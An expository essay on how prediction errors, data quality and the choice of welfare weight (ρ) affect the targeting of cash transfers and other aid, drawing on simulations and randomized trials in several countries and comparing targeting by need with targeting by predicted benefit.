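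The model can fail to match data even when the goal is only to reach as many needy people as possible. Using the actual spread of high-risk properties across neighbourhoods, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (*Who Pays the RENT?*, 2025) found that targeting eviction-prevention help at individual properties did substantially better than targeting it at neighbourhoods.

The simulation with 4,694 Ethiopian households shows how much the definition of success can matter. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained their model on three quarters of the households, using 54 traits, and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. When success meant the number of poor households reached, a small increase in the share of households paid raised that number far more than an equal increase in the share surveyed. But a payment costs about eight times as much as a survey, which cancelled the advantage.

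With ρ = 3, a small gain in data did more good than a small gain in capacity across much larger parts of the range examined, even before considering costs. The table shows why by comparing the value of a 100-dollar payment to someone with an income of 200 dollars and to someone with an income of 900 dollars, if both are below the poverty line.

| Objective | Value at 200 dollars relative to 900 dollars |
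|---|---|
| Number of poor people reached | 1 |
| ρ = 1 (log utility) | 3.8 |
| ρ = 2 | 15 |
| ρ = 3 | 59 |

Log utility is much closer to the headcount than to ρ = 3. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also ran the simulation at ρ = 2 and ρ = 4 but not at ρ = 1, so it doesn't show whether surveys still take priority under log utility. They probably do in fewer cases, because telling 200 from 900 is worth much less than at ρ = 3.

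Two of their modelling choices also affect the value of data. First, they gave every household without a scorecard the average predicted income, which is the same mistake as treating Ben like Ana. If half of the unsurveyed households lived on 200 dollars and half on 1,800, they would rank behind a surveyed household on 900, although under log utility a payment of 100 dollars would be worth on average more than twice as much to them. This choice hardly matters when the programme has surveyed 20 percent of households and pays only 5 percent, because enough of the surveyed households look poor. With few surveys and many payments, it makes missing data look more harmful than it needs to be. The second choice, training on log consumption, probably has the opposite effect, because a model trained on the gain at ρ = 3 could do more good with the same surveys.

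The planner can also change the size of the payments. With surveys fixed at 20 percent of households and ρ = 3, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that a small budget does the most good when spent on large payments to few households. Above a certain budget, the best plan switches abruptly to smaller payments for many more. When the planner could also buy more surveys, the abrupt switch disappeared, and payment size and the number of recipients rose more smoothly with the budget.

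## Welfare losses measured in cash transfer programmes

Economists have estimated the welfare lost to targeting errors by simulating cash programmes. They train a prediction model on part of a research survey, use it to choose recipients from the rest, and calculate the welfare loss relative to choosing recipients by their recorded consumption, which they treat as perfect information. The results therefore depend on the accuracy of the survey and on the assumed ρ.

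### Why the best programme misses most of the poor

Hanna and Olken ran such simulations on surveys from 2010 and 2011, with 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted their regressions on half of each survey and tested them on the other half. The budgets matched real programmes, at about 1.83 billion dollars a year in Indonesia and 274 million in Peru. They then varied the cutoff from a low one, where a few households each receive a lot, to the highest, where everybody receives a small amount, which is a universal basic income. At each cutoff they divided the budget equally among the chosen households and added up everyone's utility, with ρ = 3.

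The table shows the cutoff with the highest total in each country. The last row is an addition.

| | Indonesia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Households the programme is meant for | 33% | 28% |
| Population paid at the best cutoff | 19% | 18% |
| Exclusion error (intended households left out) | 58.2% | 52.4% |
| Inclusion error (other households paid) | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Exclusion error if predictions were perfect | 42% | 36% |

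Even with perfect predictions, a programme that pays 19 percent of people would leave out 42 percent of a group that makes up 33 percent of the population. In Indonesia, where 58 percent were left out, wrong predictions account for only about 16 of those points. The other 42 come from the decision to pay larger amounts to fewer people.

With a fixed budget, it can be right to leave out some people below the poverty line, because every new recipient takes money from the others. Suppose 100 people with incomes of 300 dollars each receive 200. They end up with 500, where an extra dollar adds about 1/500 to log utility. Adding one more person takes about 200 dollars from the group, which lowers its total utility by about 0.4. A newcomer with 900 dollars would gain only 0.201 and one with 450 would gain 0.368, so neither should be added, even if the poverty line is 1,000 dollars. Adding a newcomer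 raises total utility only if their income is below about 407 dollars. At ρ = 3 instead of log utility's ρ = 1, the threshold is 413 dollars, so the value of ρ hardly affects who should be on the list when the planner knows everyone's income.

The choice of ρ, which sets how much weight the planner gives to the poorest, matters more when the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model sorts 20 households into ten that look poor and ten that look better off. Eight of the first ten live on 300 dollars and two on 900, while two of the second ten live on 300 and eight on 900. The planner has 2,000 dollars and can pay 200 to each of the first ten or 100 to all twenty. The narrow programme adds 14 percent more utility than the broad one at ρ = 1, 13 percent more at ρ = 3 and only 1 percent more at ρ = 5. At ρ = 7 paying everyone is better, because the gain to the two households on 300 that the narrow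 programme misses outweighs the benefit of larger payments to the other eight. A stronger concern for the poorest can therefore favour a broader programme when the model sometimes fails to find them.

Hanna and Olken report that ρ = 1 and ρ = 5 lead to qualitatively similar conclusions, so the advantage of targeting over a universal payment is fairly secure. The 19 percent figure, however, is specific to ρ = 3. A universal payment would save the cost of identifying the poor, but that cost is only 0.8 percent of the budget in Indonesia and 1.7 percent in Peru. Indonesia's 2008 programme had an inclusion error of about 34 percent, far above the optimal level. Hanna and Olken conclude that even somewhat badly targeted programmes could do better than a universal one.

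### Losses at ρ = 1 in Mexico

Measurements at exactly ρ = 1 are rarer. Skoufias and Coady made some for rural Mexico in the 2007 version of their study, using a 1996 survey of 4,378 households. Their simulated programme pays the same amount to half of all households. They treated consumption as the true measure of poverty and tested five cheaper ways of choosing that half. The loss is the percentage by which the recipients' average welfare weight falls short of the average for the half of households with the lowest consumption.

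| Way of choosing recipients | Poor households missed | Loss at ρ = 1 | Loss at ρ = 2 | Loss at ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on purchases, without home-grown food | 14.0% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Reported income | 20.9% | 6.8% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Predicted probability of being poor | 24.0% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Index of possessions and housing | 32.4% | 15.7% | 18.5% | 12.4% |
| Share of spending that goes on food | 40.9% | 24.0% | 32.2% | 35.1% |

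Under log utility, every method loses a smaller share of welfare than the share of poor households it misses. The predicted probability, which resembles the PROGRESA programme's method, misses almost a quarter of the poor and loses 8.5 percent of welfare. The food share loses 24 percent of welfare, but it is a very poor guide, missing 41 percent of the poor when a lottery would miss 50 percent.

Raising ρ from 1 to 5 reduces the loss for the first four methods and increases it for the food share. At ρ = 5, nearly all the welfare comes from payments to the very poorest households. The first four methods seldom miss those households, so they look almost perfect however many mistakes they make near the line. The food share misses too many of the poorest households.

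The loss for purchases is small partly because purchases are a large part of consumption and any misreporting affects both numbers. Skoufias and Coady accept that a fuller measure of consumption might have made this method look worse. They also dropped the lowest and highest 1 percent of consumption figures, which removed some of the households with the largest weights. Losses were higher in the towns, where the simulated programme aimed at the poorest quarter, and ranged from 5.5 to 32.1 percent at ρ = 1. In the 2002 version of the study, where larger payments went to families with more children of certain ages, rural losses were only 1.8 to 15.7 percent.

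### A more accurate model with a larger loss

In these Mexican simulations, every method pays the same number of households. Dietrich and colleagues simulated programmes in which the model also determines how many people share the budget, and found that this can reverse the ranking of two models.

Dietrich and colleagues compared two models using a 2004–2005 survey of 11,280 households in Malawi, 65 percent of which were poor. One was a linear regression, and the other was a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns. They trained both on 80 percent of the households and tested them on the rest. The boosting model explained 62 percent of the variation in consumption, against 58 percent for the regression, and classified 81 percent of households correctly, against 80 percent. It nevertheless caused the larger welfare loss. The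 budget was one unit of money for each household that was truly poor, split equally among the households each model classified as poor. When the researchers instead paid the same number of households under both models, the difference in welfare loss largely disappeared, which suggests that payment size was the main cause.

Their welfare weights strengthen this effect because they give the last dollar of a payment the same value as the first. With a fixed budget, total welfare then depends only on the average weight of the people listed, and any model that lists more people is likely to include some with low weights.

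For example, a programme might have 1,000 dollars to divide equally among the households it selects, with a poverty line of 1,000, five households on 300 and five on 800. Paying all ten reaches everyone who is poor and gives an average weight of 2.29 at ρ = 1. If a model identifies only the five on 300, half the poor are missed, but the average weight is 3.33, which is 45 percent higher than with perfect information about who is poor. Calculating log utility from incomes after the payments reduces this advantage to 26 percent. Equal payments to every poor household are a weak benchmark because they are not the best use of the money. Part of the measured loss from the Malawian boosting model therefore comes from spreading the budget widely, and the planner can correct that without a better model by fixing the number of recipients or lowering the cutoff.

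### Errors in the data that define poverty

All of these comparisons treat the survey's record of consumption as correct. If the record is systematically wrong, the model learns the error, and a test on the same kind of data will not reveal it. Machine learning researchers call this label bias, where the label is the quantity the model learns to predict.

Dietrich and colleagues measured the welfare loss from recall error using a survey experiment run in Tanzania in 2007 and 2008. The survey randomly assigned about 4,000 households to eight ways of recording consumption, in which some households recalled what they had consumed over a past period and others kept a diary. People forget some of what they consumed, so 44 percent of households looked poor when measured by recall, compared with 37 percent when measured by diary. The researchers trained one model on recalled consumption and another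 on diaries, then tested both on the same diary households.

The recall model classified 70 percent of households correctly and the diary model 72 percent. But the recall model classified 53 percent of the test households as poor, while the diary model classified 39 percent as poor, which is about the true share. Under a fixed budget, the recall model's payments were therefore about a quarter smaller. It missed fewer poor households but lost more welfare, by up to 5 percentage points. A government with only recall data would not see this difference, which is nearly 30 percent of the total loss. Using only the most closely supervised diaries as the truth raised the hidden share to almost half. That estimate comes from just 105 test households, so the 30 percent estimate is safer.

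Smaller households bore most of the extra loss. Training on recall data added about 8 points among households with five members or fewer, against less than 3 among larger ones. One person answering for a large family often doesn't know what everyone else ate or bought, so recall understates consumption most in large families. The model then overestimates how strongly a large household size predicts poverty, and it places small households lower on the list than large ones with the same true consumption. Holding the number of recipients fixed would prevent payments from being too small, but it would not correct this error, which changes the order of households.

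The results here also depend on the adjustment for household size. These figures use consumption per person. When Dietrich and colleagues instead divided consumption by the square root of household size, recall bias accounted for 80 percent of the loss among smaller households.

The survey season can have a similar effect. Interviewers in Malawi surveyed randomly chosen areas over a full year and found that 61 percent of households were poor in the harvest months and 69 percent in the lean months before the next harvest. When tested on harvest-season households, a model trained on lean-season data overestimated the poverty rate by 16 percentage points. Payments based on it were about 15 percent smaller than those based on a model trained on harvest-season data, and its welfare loss at ρ = 0.7 was almost 5 points larger. The two models gave different results for 16 percent of the smaller households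 but only 5 percent of the larger ones.

The seasonal result is harder to interpret than the one from Tanzania, because a supervised diary is a better record than memory, but neither season is the correct one, as Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge. A planner who wants to know a household's usual consumption should train the model on data from both seasons. Still, the experiment shows that a survey done in only a few months can change where a large share of the money goes.

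### Paying for accuracy

In Indonesia and Peru, the cost of finding the poor was too small to matter. This cost matters more when a programme screens many households and has little to give each one. Aiken and colleagues applied Hanna and Olken's method, again with ρ = 3, to the programme in Bangladesh, which had to screen about 100,000 households. They subtracted the cost of each way of choosing recipients from a budget of 5 million dollars.

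Besides the 45-trait proxy means test, the study tried meetings at which neighbours ranked each other, and a model that predicts consumption from mobile phone records, such as call frequency, credit top-ups and distance travelled. The table compares the resulting gain in utility with the gain if the planner knew everyone's consumption at no cost.

| Method | Poorest 21 percent correctly found | Share of the perfect-information gain |
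|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | 58.5% |
| Phone records | 32% | 45.1% |
| Community meetings | 26% | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 21% | 32.6% |

The proxy means test therefore loses 41.5 percent of the possible welfare, far more than similar methods lost in Mexico. The programme was narrower, ρ was higher, and households in this small region differ less than households across rural Mexico, so they are harder to tell apart. Counting how many of the poorest households each method reaches exaggerates the differences in welfare between methods. The lottery reaches 40 percent as many of these households as the test does but achieves 56 percent as much welfare, because its payments also go to people just above the cutoff.

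In Bangladesh, screening by proxy means test would cost 177,900 dollars and leave payments of 229 dollars, while screening by phone records would cost 46,600 dollars and leave payments of 236 dollars. The extra 7 dollars per payment does not make up for the phone method's lower accuracy, so the test gives the larger welfare gain. In Togo, the phone method did better, achieving 68.1 percent of the perfect gain against 65.7 percent for the test. The programme there had the same budget but screened 207,000 households, at an assumed cost of 4 dollars each instead of 1.25. However, the Togolese comparison favours the phone method because it covers only households whose numbers matched the phone companies' records, whereas in Bangladesh households without a usable number were ranked last for aid.

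Aiken and colleagues estimate that, if the test costs 4 dollars per household, phone records do better when the budget per household screened is below about 15 dollars with the Bangladeshi data, or below about 51 dollars with the Togolese data. Of 95 countries, 66 spend more than 51 dollars per household on cash assistance, so the test is the better choice for them on either estimate. Ten spend less than 15 dollars, so phone records are the better choice for them. For the remaining 19, the choice depends on which country's data apply better.

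Log utility (ρ = 1) would move these thresholds in favour of the cheaper method. At ρ = 0 the cheapest method is the best, and accuracy becomes more valuable as ρ rises. Aiken and colleagues find that the methods differ less when ρ is low, and that in Togo a very high ρ makes the test the better choice. A planner at ρ = 1 should therefore expect a smaller loss from prediction errors than the 41.5 percent in Bangladesh and be willing to pay less to avoid it.

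### What a simulated programme leaves out

Simulations assume that every household the model selects is paid, but in practice many eligible families never enrol, which can make targeting better or worse. In an Indonesian experiment described by Hanna and Olken, families had to travel to apply, which took about three hours in total, instead of waiting for officials to visit every house. Many better-off families did not apply because they expected to be turned down, and the recipients were about 20 percent poorer than under automatic enrolment. A complicated form could do the opposite by discouraging people who read poorly. The simulations also leave out families the survey failed to find, who may be among the poorest.

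The sum of utilities also does not reflect whether similar households are treated alike. If two neighbours each live on 500 dollars, the total gain is the same whichever one gets a payment of 100 dollars, and splitting the money would raise it only from 0.182 to 0.191. The neighbours may care about unequal treatment much more than this small difference suggests. Hanna and Olken compared each household with those within five percentiles of it in the income ranking. When inclusion errors were between 30 and 40 percent, similar households got different treatment about 20 percent of the time in Peru and 30 percent in Indonesia. A universal payment avoids this, and it may also win enough political support to raise the budget, which the simulations hold fixed.

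The other large omission is the ageing of data. The simulations choose recipients with fresh data, but governments often wait about three years between censuses, while families lose jobs, have children or recover from a bad harvest. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses 9 percentage points of accuracy for every year that its data age. Using one census for several years lowers the cost per payment, but an evaluation on the day of the census will understate the welfare loss over the life of the programme.

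According to Devpolicy's *Who gets help and why* (2026), Indonesian media reported in September 2025 that 45 percent of social assistance recipients may have been mistargeted. Officials began checking 12 million recipients and removed 1.9 million whom they judged ineligible, which set off protests and complaints. The 45 percent figure is only a count of errors, so it does not measure how much welfare the programme lost.

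## Predicting who is poor versus predicting who will benefit

So far, a payment of 100 dollars has counted as a gain of 100 dollars for whoever receives it. But households use the same payment differently. One may buy a cow and still earn money from it two years later, while another repays a debt and is soon no better off than before. The effects of training and medical care vary even more, because they may do nothing for some people. Researchers call the change that aid causes in a person's outcome the treatment effect. If it differs between people, the planner has to predict both their treatment effects and their incomes.

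### Two predictions in one formula

Suppose a household's income would be y without aid, and aid would raise it by Δ (the Greek letter delta). The log gain has the same form as before, with the effect in place of the payment:

ln(1 + Δ/y)

Suppose aid would add 50 dollars to the income of a household living on 500 dollars, and 400 dollars to the income of one living on 2,000. A planner who targets by need, choosing the people who would be worst off without aid, helps the poorer household, while one who targets by benefit, choosing the people whose outcomes aid would change the most, helps the other. A planner who maximizes total log income also helps the household on 2,000, because its income would rise by 20 percent, a log gain of 0.182, while the poorer household's would rise by only 10 percent, a log gain of 0.095.

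That choice depends on the prediction of 400 dollars being right. If the true effect is 200, both incomes rise by 10 percent and the households tie. If it is 100, the poorer household should come first, because its log income rises by 0.095 and the richer household's by 0.049. The households would also tie if the effect really were 400 but the richer household lived on 4,000 dollars, because only the ratio of gain to income, Δ/y, matters.

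A small percentage error in predicted income therefore changes the predicted gain by about as much as the same percentage error in the predicted effect. Overestimating the poorer household's effect by 10 percent raises its predicted gain by 9.5 percent, and underestimating its income by 10 percent raises it by 10.5 percent. This is true only for log utility. For other values of ρ, a small gain is worth about Δ/y^ρ, so a percentage error in income matters ρ times as much as the same percentage error in the effect. The choice between the two households also depends on ρ. Even if the true effects are 50 and 400 dollars, the poorer household comes first at any ρ above about 1.45.

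Large percentage errors are more likely in estimates of aid's effect than in estimates of income, because a survey can record a household's income but nobody can observe the same household both with and without aid. Suppose 100 similar households have an average income of 1,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 500. Surveying all of them gives their average income with a standard error of 50 dollars, or 5 percent. To estimate the effect of aid, the planner has to help 50 of them and compare their average income with that of the other 50. The standard error of that difference is 100 dollars. If the true effect is also 100 dollars, the standard error is 100 percent of the effect, compared with 5 percent for average income.

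A planner can predict income from an ordinary survey taken before the programme starts, but usually needs an experiment that assigns aid at random to estimate its effect reliably. Otherwise the people who received aid may differ from those who did not, perhaps because the most ambitious applied. According to *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026), ignoring this kind of selection does not change the planner's assessment of who is disadvantaged, but it distorts the assessment of who stands to gain.

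### Cash transfers in Kenya

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, predicted both who was poor and who would benefit from a GiveDirectly programme in rural western Kenya. In randomly chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof received about 1,000 dollars, three quarters of an average local household's yearly spending, in three instalments over eight months. Their 2022 working paper of the same title describes the data, which cover 4,749 eligible households from villages with and without transfers. The researchers interviewed these households again between 9 and 31 months after payments were due to begin.

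They trained two models on 16 traits like those used in proxy means tests, such as household size, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before. One model predicts consumption per person without the transfer, and the other predicts the transfer's effect on the whole household's consumption. Both are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The half of households with the lowest predicted consumption are the "most deprived", and the half with the largest predicted effects are the "most impacted". Only 26 percent of the most deprived are also among the most impacted.

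The table shows actual outcomes for the households in each group, in dollars adjusted for local prices. It comes from a version of the analysis that trained the consumption model only on villages without transfers. The last column, added here, divides the effect by consumption per person, which approximates the total log gain of a household's members. Household size nearly cancels out because a larger household splits the money among more people but has more people who gain.

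| Group | Consumption per person without aid | Effect on household consumption | Effect divided by consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 729 | 310 | 0.43 |
| Most deprived half | 505 | 274 | 0.54 |
| Most impacted half | 910 | 405 | 0.45 |
| Half chosen using both predictions | 554 | 429 | 0.77 |

For a planner with log utility, targeting by benefit alone would do little better than a lottery, because the households with the largest effects are also better off. Targeting by need alone would do somewhat better. Using both predictions finds households that are nearly as poor as those chosen by need alone and gain even more than those chosen by benefit alone. Ratios of group averages are only a rough guide, since they ignore differences within each group. The planner in the last row also has a slightly different utility curve, under which a dollar loses about a tenth of its value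 for every extra 100 dollars of consumption per person.

Haushofer and colleagues also calculated, for several values of ρ, which half of households a planner should treat and how much that half overlaps with each group.

| ρ | Share of the most deprived in the best half | Share of the most impacted in the best half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 87% |
| 1 (log utility) | 43% | 78% |
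| 2 | 53% | 68% |
| 4 | 64% | 59% |

A lottery would include 50 percent of each group. Under log utility, the best half contains fewer of the most deprived than that, even though the planner values a dollar more when it goes to a poorer person. The balance shifts towards the deprived only when ρ is 2 or more, and even at ρ = 4 the best half leaves out more than a third of them. When the outcome is income rather than consumption, the best half under log utility includes 54 percent of the most deprived and 90 percent of the most impacted.

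These figures probably understate how many poor households a log planner would choose. The model predicted negative consumption for a few households, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the researchers added the same constant to everyone's predicted consumption. This raised the lowest prediction to 200 dollars, about a quarter of the extreme poverty line, but it also weakened the priority of the poorest. Because the lowest prediction had been negative, the constant was more than 200 dollars. A dollar for someone on 500 dollars therefore counted at most 1.7 times as much as a dollar for someone on 1,000, instead of twice as much.

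Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting by need alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. For the best half to include 96 percent of the most deprived, a dollar has to be worth about 1,800 times as much to someone on 500 dollars as to someone on 1,000. Estimates of ρ between 1 and 2 imply a factor of at most 4.

### Large families and widows

Household size predicts both consumption and the effect of the transfer better than any other trait. The most deprived households have three members on average, and the most impacted have six. A widow answered the survey or headed the household in 36 percent of the most deprived households and 12 percent of the most impacted.

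Households with larger predicted effects on consumption also had larger predicted effects on income and assets, and this pattern was as strong in the first months as later. That does not fit well with the explanation that the most affected households simply spent the money while others saved it, in which case the measured effect would reflect patience rather than benefit. Haushofer and colleagues think it more likely that these households had better opportunities to invest. For example, a family with several working adults can spare one for a risky but profitable business.

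A household can gain little from aid because of the same disadvantage that the aid is meant to relieve. Haushofer and colleagues warn that targeting the households that would benefit most may deepen existing inequalities, because widows and families with few working-age adults gained less from the grants. They suggest that such households may need longer or larger support, or help with whatever holds them back. They also suggest that a country could aim one programme at those who gain most and another at the most deprived. Their data cover less than three years of results from a single large grant, in villages where most families own land.

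The conflict between need and benefit also depends on the outcome measured. On a food security index that counts skipped meals and days without food, the most deprived gained at least as much as the most impacted, so a planner who cares mainly about hunger would see little conflict in these villages.

The estimated effects are uncertain, even though the sample is large for an experiment in poor villages. In the working paper's main analysis, consumption rose by 405 dollars in the most impacted half and by 247 dollars in the most deprived half. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −31 to 268 dollars. For assets and income, the researchers could not rule out that the transfer had the same effect on every household.

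### One error that spoils both predictions

A planner who uses simpler methods can wrongly predict both who is poor and who will benefit. When Haushofer and colleagues replaced the random forest with ordinary regressions, the half of households with the largest predicted effects were expected to gain 821 dollars each. They actually gained 351, hardly more than the 335 gained by the households the regressions classified as most deprived.

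Part of the reason is that picking the highest predictions also picks the largest overestimates. The working paper suggests another cause, which is that a regression estimates the effect of aid by predicting a household's consumption with and without aid and subtracting the second from the first. Suppose a household would consume 1,000 dollars without aid and 1,100 with it, so its true log gain is 0.095. If the model underestimates consumption without aid by 100 dollars, the household appears to start at 900 dollars and gain 200, so its predicted log gain is 0.201. A 10 percent error in one prediction doubles the estimated effect and more than doubles the log gain. The household looks both poorer and more responsive to aid than it is, so a log planner is especially likely to choose it by mistake.

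Random forests designed for treatment effects avoid much of this, because they search directly for traits that separate large effects from small ones. Their predictions were closer to the actual averages.

### Five randomized trials

The Kenyan study covers one programme. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) compares targeting by need, targeting by benefit and a lottery in five trials. In the last three trials, need means predicted pain or low predicted test scores rather than poverty.

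| Trial | People or households | Aid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-poor families, India | 796 | Large one-time grant | Household spending |
| National Supported Work, United States | 722 | Job training | Income in 1978 |
| Surgery patients | 236 | Gargling with licorice solution | Throat pain after 4 hours, from 0 to 7 |
| Chronic headache patients | 401 | Acupuncture | Headache severity after a year, from 0 to 5 |
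| Tennessee kindergartens | 3,712 | Smaller classes | Test scores |

Sharma and Wilder judged each method by the sum of outcomes, by a weighted sum that favours people in greater need, and by Nash welfare. For Nash welfare they averaged the logarithms of the outcomes, after raising the outcomes so that the lowest was 1.

They first trained models on the participants' recorded traits, as a real planner would. Targeting by benefit then did significantly better than targeting by need in only one trial, the Tennessee schools, and in most of the others the two were indistinguishable. Results under Nash welfare were similar. Data on a few hundred people and a handful of traits are not enough to learn who gains most.

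To see what better predictions could achieve, Sharma and Wilder then ranked people by effects estimated from their own trial outcomes, which no planner could know in advance. Targeting by benefit now gave a significantly larger sum of outcomes in every trial.

They also tested whether this advantage survives biased data. To imitate a study without random assignment, they removed the aid recipients with the largest estimated effects and the non-recipients with the smallest, up to 40 percent. Targeting by the biased estimates of benefit still matched or beat targeting by need on the sum of outcomes. It also gave higher Nash welfare in four of the five trials, even with severe bias. The exception was the trial among the ultra-poor in India, where targeting by need gave higher Nash welfare when the bias was high.

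The advantage in this second test is probably exaggerated. Suppose half the participants get aid, and the model predicts that a man will earn 1,000 dollars with or without it. He gets the aid, which does nothing for him, but by luck he earns 2,000. The method divides the 1,000-dollar difference between his actual and predicted income by his one-half chance of getting aid, then adds the result to his predicted income with aid. It therefore estimates that he earns 3,000 dollars with aid and 1,000 without, an effect of 2,000. This puts him near the top of the ranking, and the test then uses the same earnings to calculate how much good the ranking did. Errors like this average out when the planner estimates the effect on a large group, but not when the planner ranks individuals by their estimated effects.

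### How much weight would justify targeting by need?

Sharma and Wilder also asked how strongly a planner must favour people in need before targeting by need becomes the better choice. They ranked people from 0 for the least need to 1 for the greatest, and gave each person a weight proportional to

e^(α × rank)

At α = 0 everyone counts equally. The person three quarters of the way up the ranking has e^(α/2) times the weight of the person a quarter of the way up, so the ratio is 2 at α = 1.39 and about 4.5 at α = 3. The table converts the reported values of α into this ratio. A ratio of 1 means targeting by need was at least as good as targeting by benefit even when everyone counts equally, and "none" means no ratio up to 100 was enough.

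| Trial | Effects estimated from people's own outcomes, 20% removed | Same, 40% removed | Effects predicted from traits, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-poor families | 9.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Job training | 9.5 | 1.6 | None |
| Licorice gargle | 26 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Acupuncture | 29 | 18 | 90 |
| Smaller classes | None | None | 2.7 |

Sharma and Wilder conclude that when targeting by benefit works at all, only rather extreme weights justify targeting by need. Log utility gives a ratio of 4.5 only if one person's income is 4.5 times the other's. If it is twice the other's, a ratio of 4.5 requires a ρ of about 2.2. In the last column, however, two trials need no extra weight. The thresholds there also vary erratically as the bias changes. For acupuncture, they go from 4.5 with 10 percent of the data removed to none with 15 percent and 90 with 20 percent. With so few patients, these thresholds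 can't support a precise conclusion.

### Logarithms of headaches and test marks

A further problem with the Nash results is that a logarithm makes sense only if the outcome has a meaningful zero. Household spending and income have one, unlike headache scores and test marks.

A high headache score is bad, so the scale has to be reversed first. One way is to subtract the severity from 6, so that the worst headache gets 1 and no headache gets 6. Easing the worst headache by one point then adds ln 2, or 0.69, and curing the mildest adds ln(6/5), or 0.18, so the sickest patient has almost four times the priority. If the scale runs from 10 to 15 instead, the ratio is only 1.4 for the same patients. Requiring the lowest value to be 1 doesn't fix the ratio either. If doctors recorded severity in tenths of a point, the values would run from 1 to 51, and easing the worst headache by a full point would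 count 11 times as much as curing the mildest. The Nash product normally doesn't depend on units, but it does when the minimum is set at 1, because the minimum then equals one unit, whatever the size of that unit.

Test marks have the same flaw. If two pupils score 20 and 60, the logarithm makes an extra mark worth three times as much for the weaker pupil. Adding ten questions that everybody can answer raises the scores to 30 and 70 and cuts the ratio to 2.3, though neither pupil's knowledge has changed.

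Income is better suited to logarithms, but setting a minimum of one dollar causes problems here too. If a trainee would earn nothing without the course and 1,000 dollars with it, the log gain is 6.9, ten times the gain from raising an income from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars. One person who finds a job can therefore outweigh many who move to better-paid ones.

Only two of the five trials are therefore very informative about log utility of income. When the data were badly biased, targeting by need did better among the ultra-poor in India, while targeting by benefit did better in the American job programme. The problem does not affect the results for plain sums, which don't need a zero point.

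### Making do with rough estimates

Even when effects are hard to estimate, a planner need not rely on need alone, because an accurate prediction of what would happen without aid can help to predict the effect of aid. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses an experiment with more than 53,000 community college students in New York, some of whom received reminders to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share of students who applied by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent.

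Targeting the students least likely to apply did very badly, even though they seemed to need the reminder most. Estimating each student's effect directly did better than choosing at random but was noisy. The best approach predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder and assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the factor is 1.3, a student with a 50 percent chance moves to 56.5 percent, while one with a 5 percent chance moves only to 6.4 and one with a 95 percent chance only to 96.1. The experiment is then needed only to estimate that factor, and the rest comes from predicting who will apply, which is easier. Reminding the half of students this approach ranks highest would achieve about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding all of them. The approach fails if the assumed pattern is wrong, and cash transfers may follow a very different one.

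Rough estimates of benefit can also be good enough for choosing whom to treat. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) studies a planner who picks whole groups, such as schools or age brackets, for treatment. Groups with effects far above or below the cutoff are easy to classify, and misclassifying groups close to it loses little benefit, just as with incomes. The paper proves that if the groups' effects are spread out reasonably evenly, halving the shortfall from the best possible total takes twice as many trial participants, while estimating every group's effect twice as accurately takes four times as many. In five real trials, good allocations needed even fewer participants than the theory predicts.

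This result is less encouraging when a programme's effects vary little, because a random choice of groups then also comes close to the best total. If half of the groups gain 90 dollars per person and the other half gain 110, choosing half of the groups at random achieves 91 percent of the best total on average. Casacuberta and Hardt also maximize the total effect, which corresponds to ρ = 0, so a log planner would have to apply their method to effects relative to income.

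Planners can also collect better data while still giving priority to the people in greatest need. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, propose a design for programmes with waiting lists. The programme assigns applicants to a priority queue at random, with probabilities that depend on their assessed risk, rather than by a fixed rule. People at high risk are still more likely to get help early, and the randomisation lets researchers estimate the effect of that help.

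### Helping the worst off whatever the effect

Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that they judge a programme only by its consequences for people's outcomes. They write that a planner who does not share that view may do better to target vulnerability directly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that there can be strong moral reasons to put need first, and that doing so may match public views on who deserves help.

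Log utility and the priority view both multiply a person's weight by the size of their gain, so neither gives a planner a reason to aid the poorest person in a village if the aid would do nothing for them. Someone who would still give it must think that the poorest have a claim on the money itself, or that a society owes them a sign of concern even if it doesn't change what they consume. No value of ρ can express either belief, because any weight multiplied by a gain of zero is zero.

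The belief is more plausible for cash than for acupuncture. A widow who receives 1,000 dollars can spend it as she likes, and a survey a year later may miss some of the benefit, such as no longer worrying about a debt. The measured effect on her consumption could be small even though she benefited as much as anyone. A planner who suspects this should put less trust in the estimated effects of cash and give more weight to need, while still checking that a training course teaches its poorest trainees something they can use.
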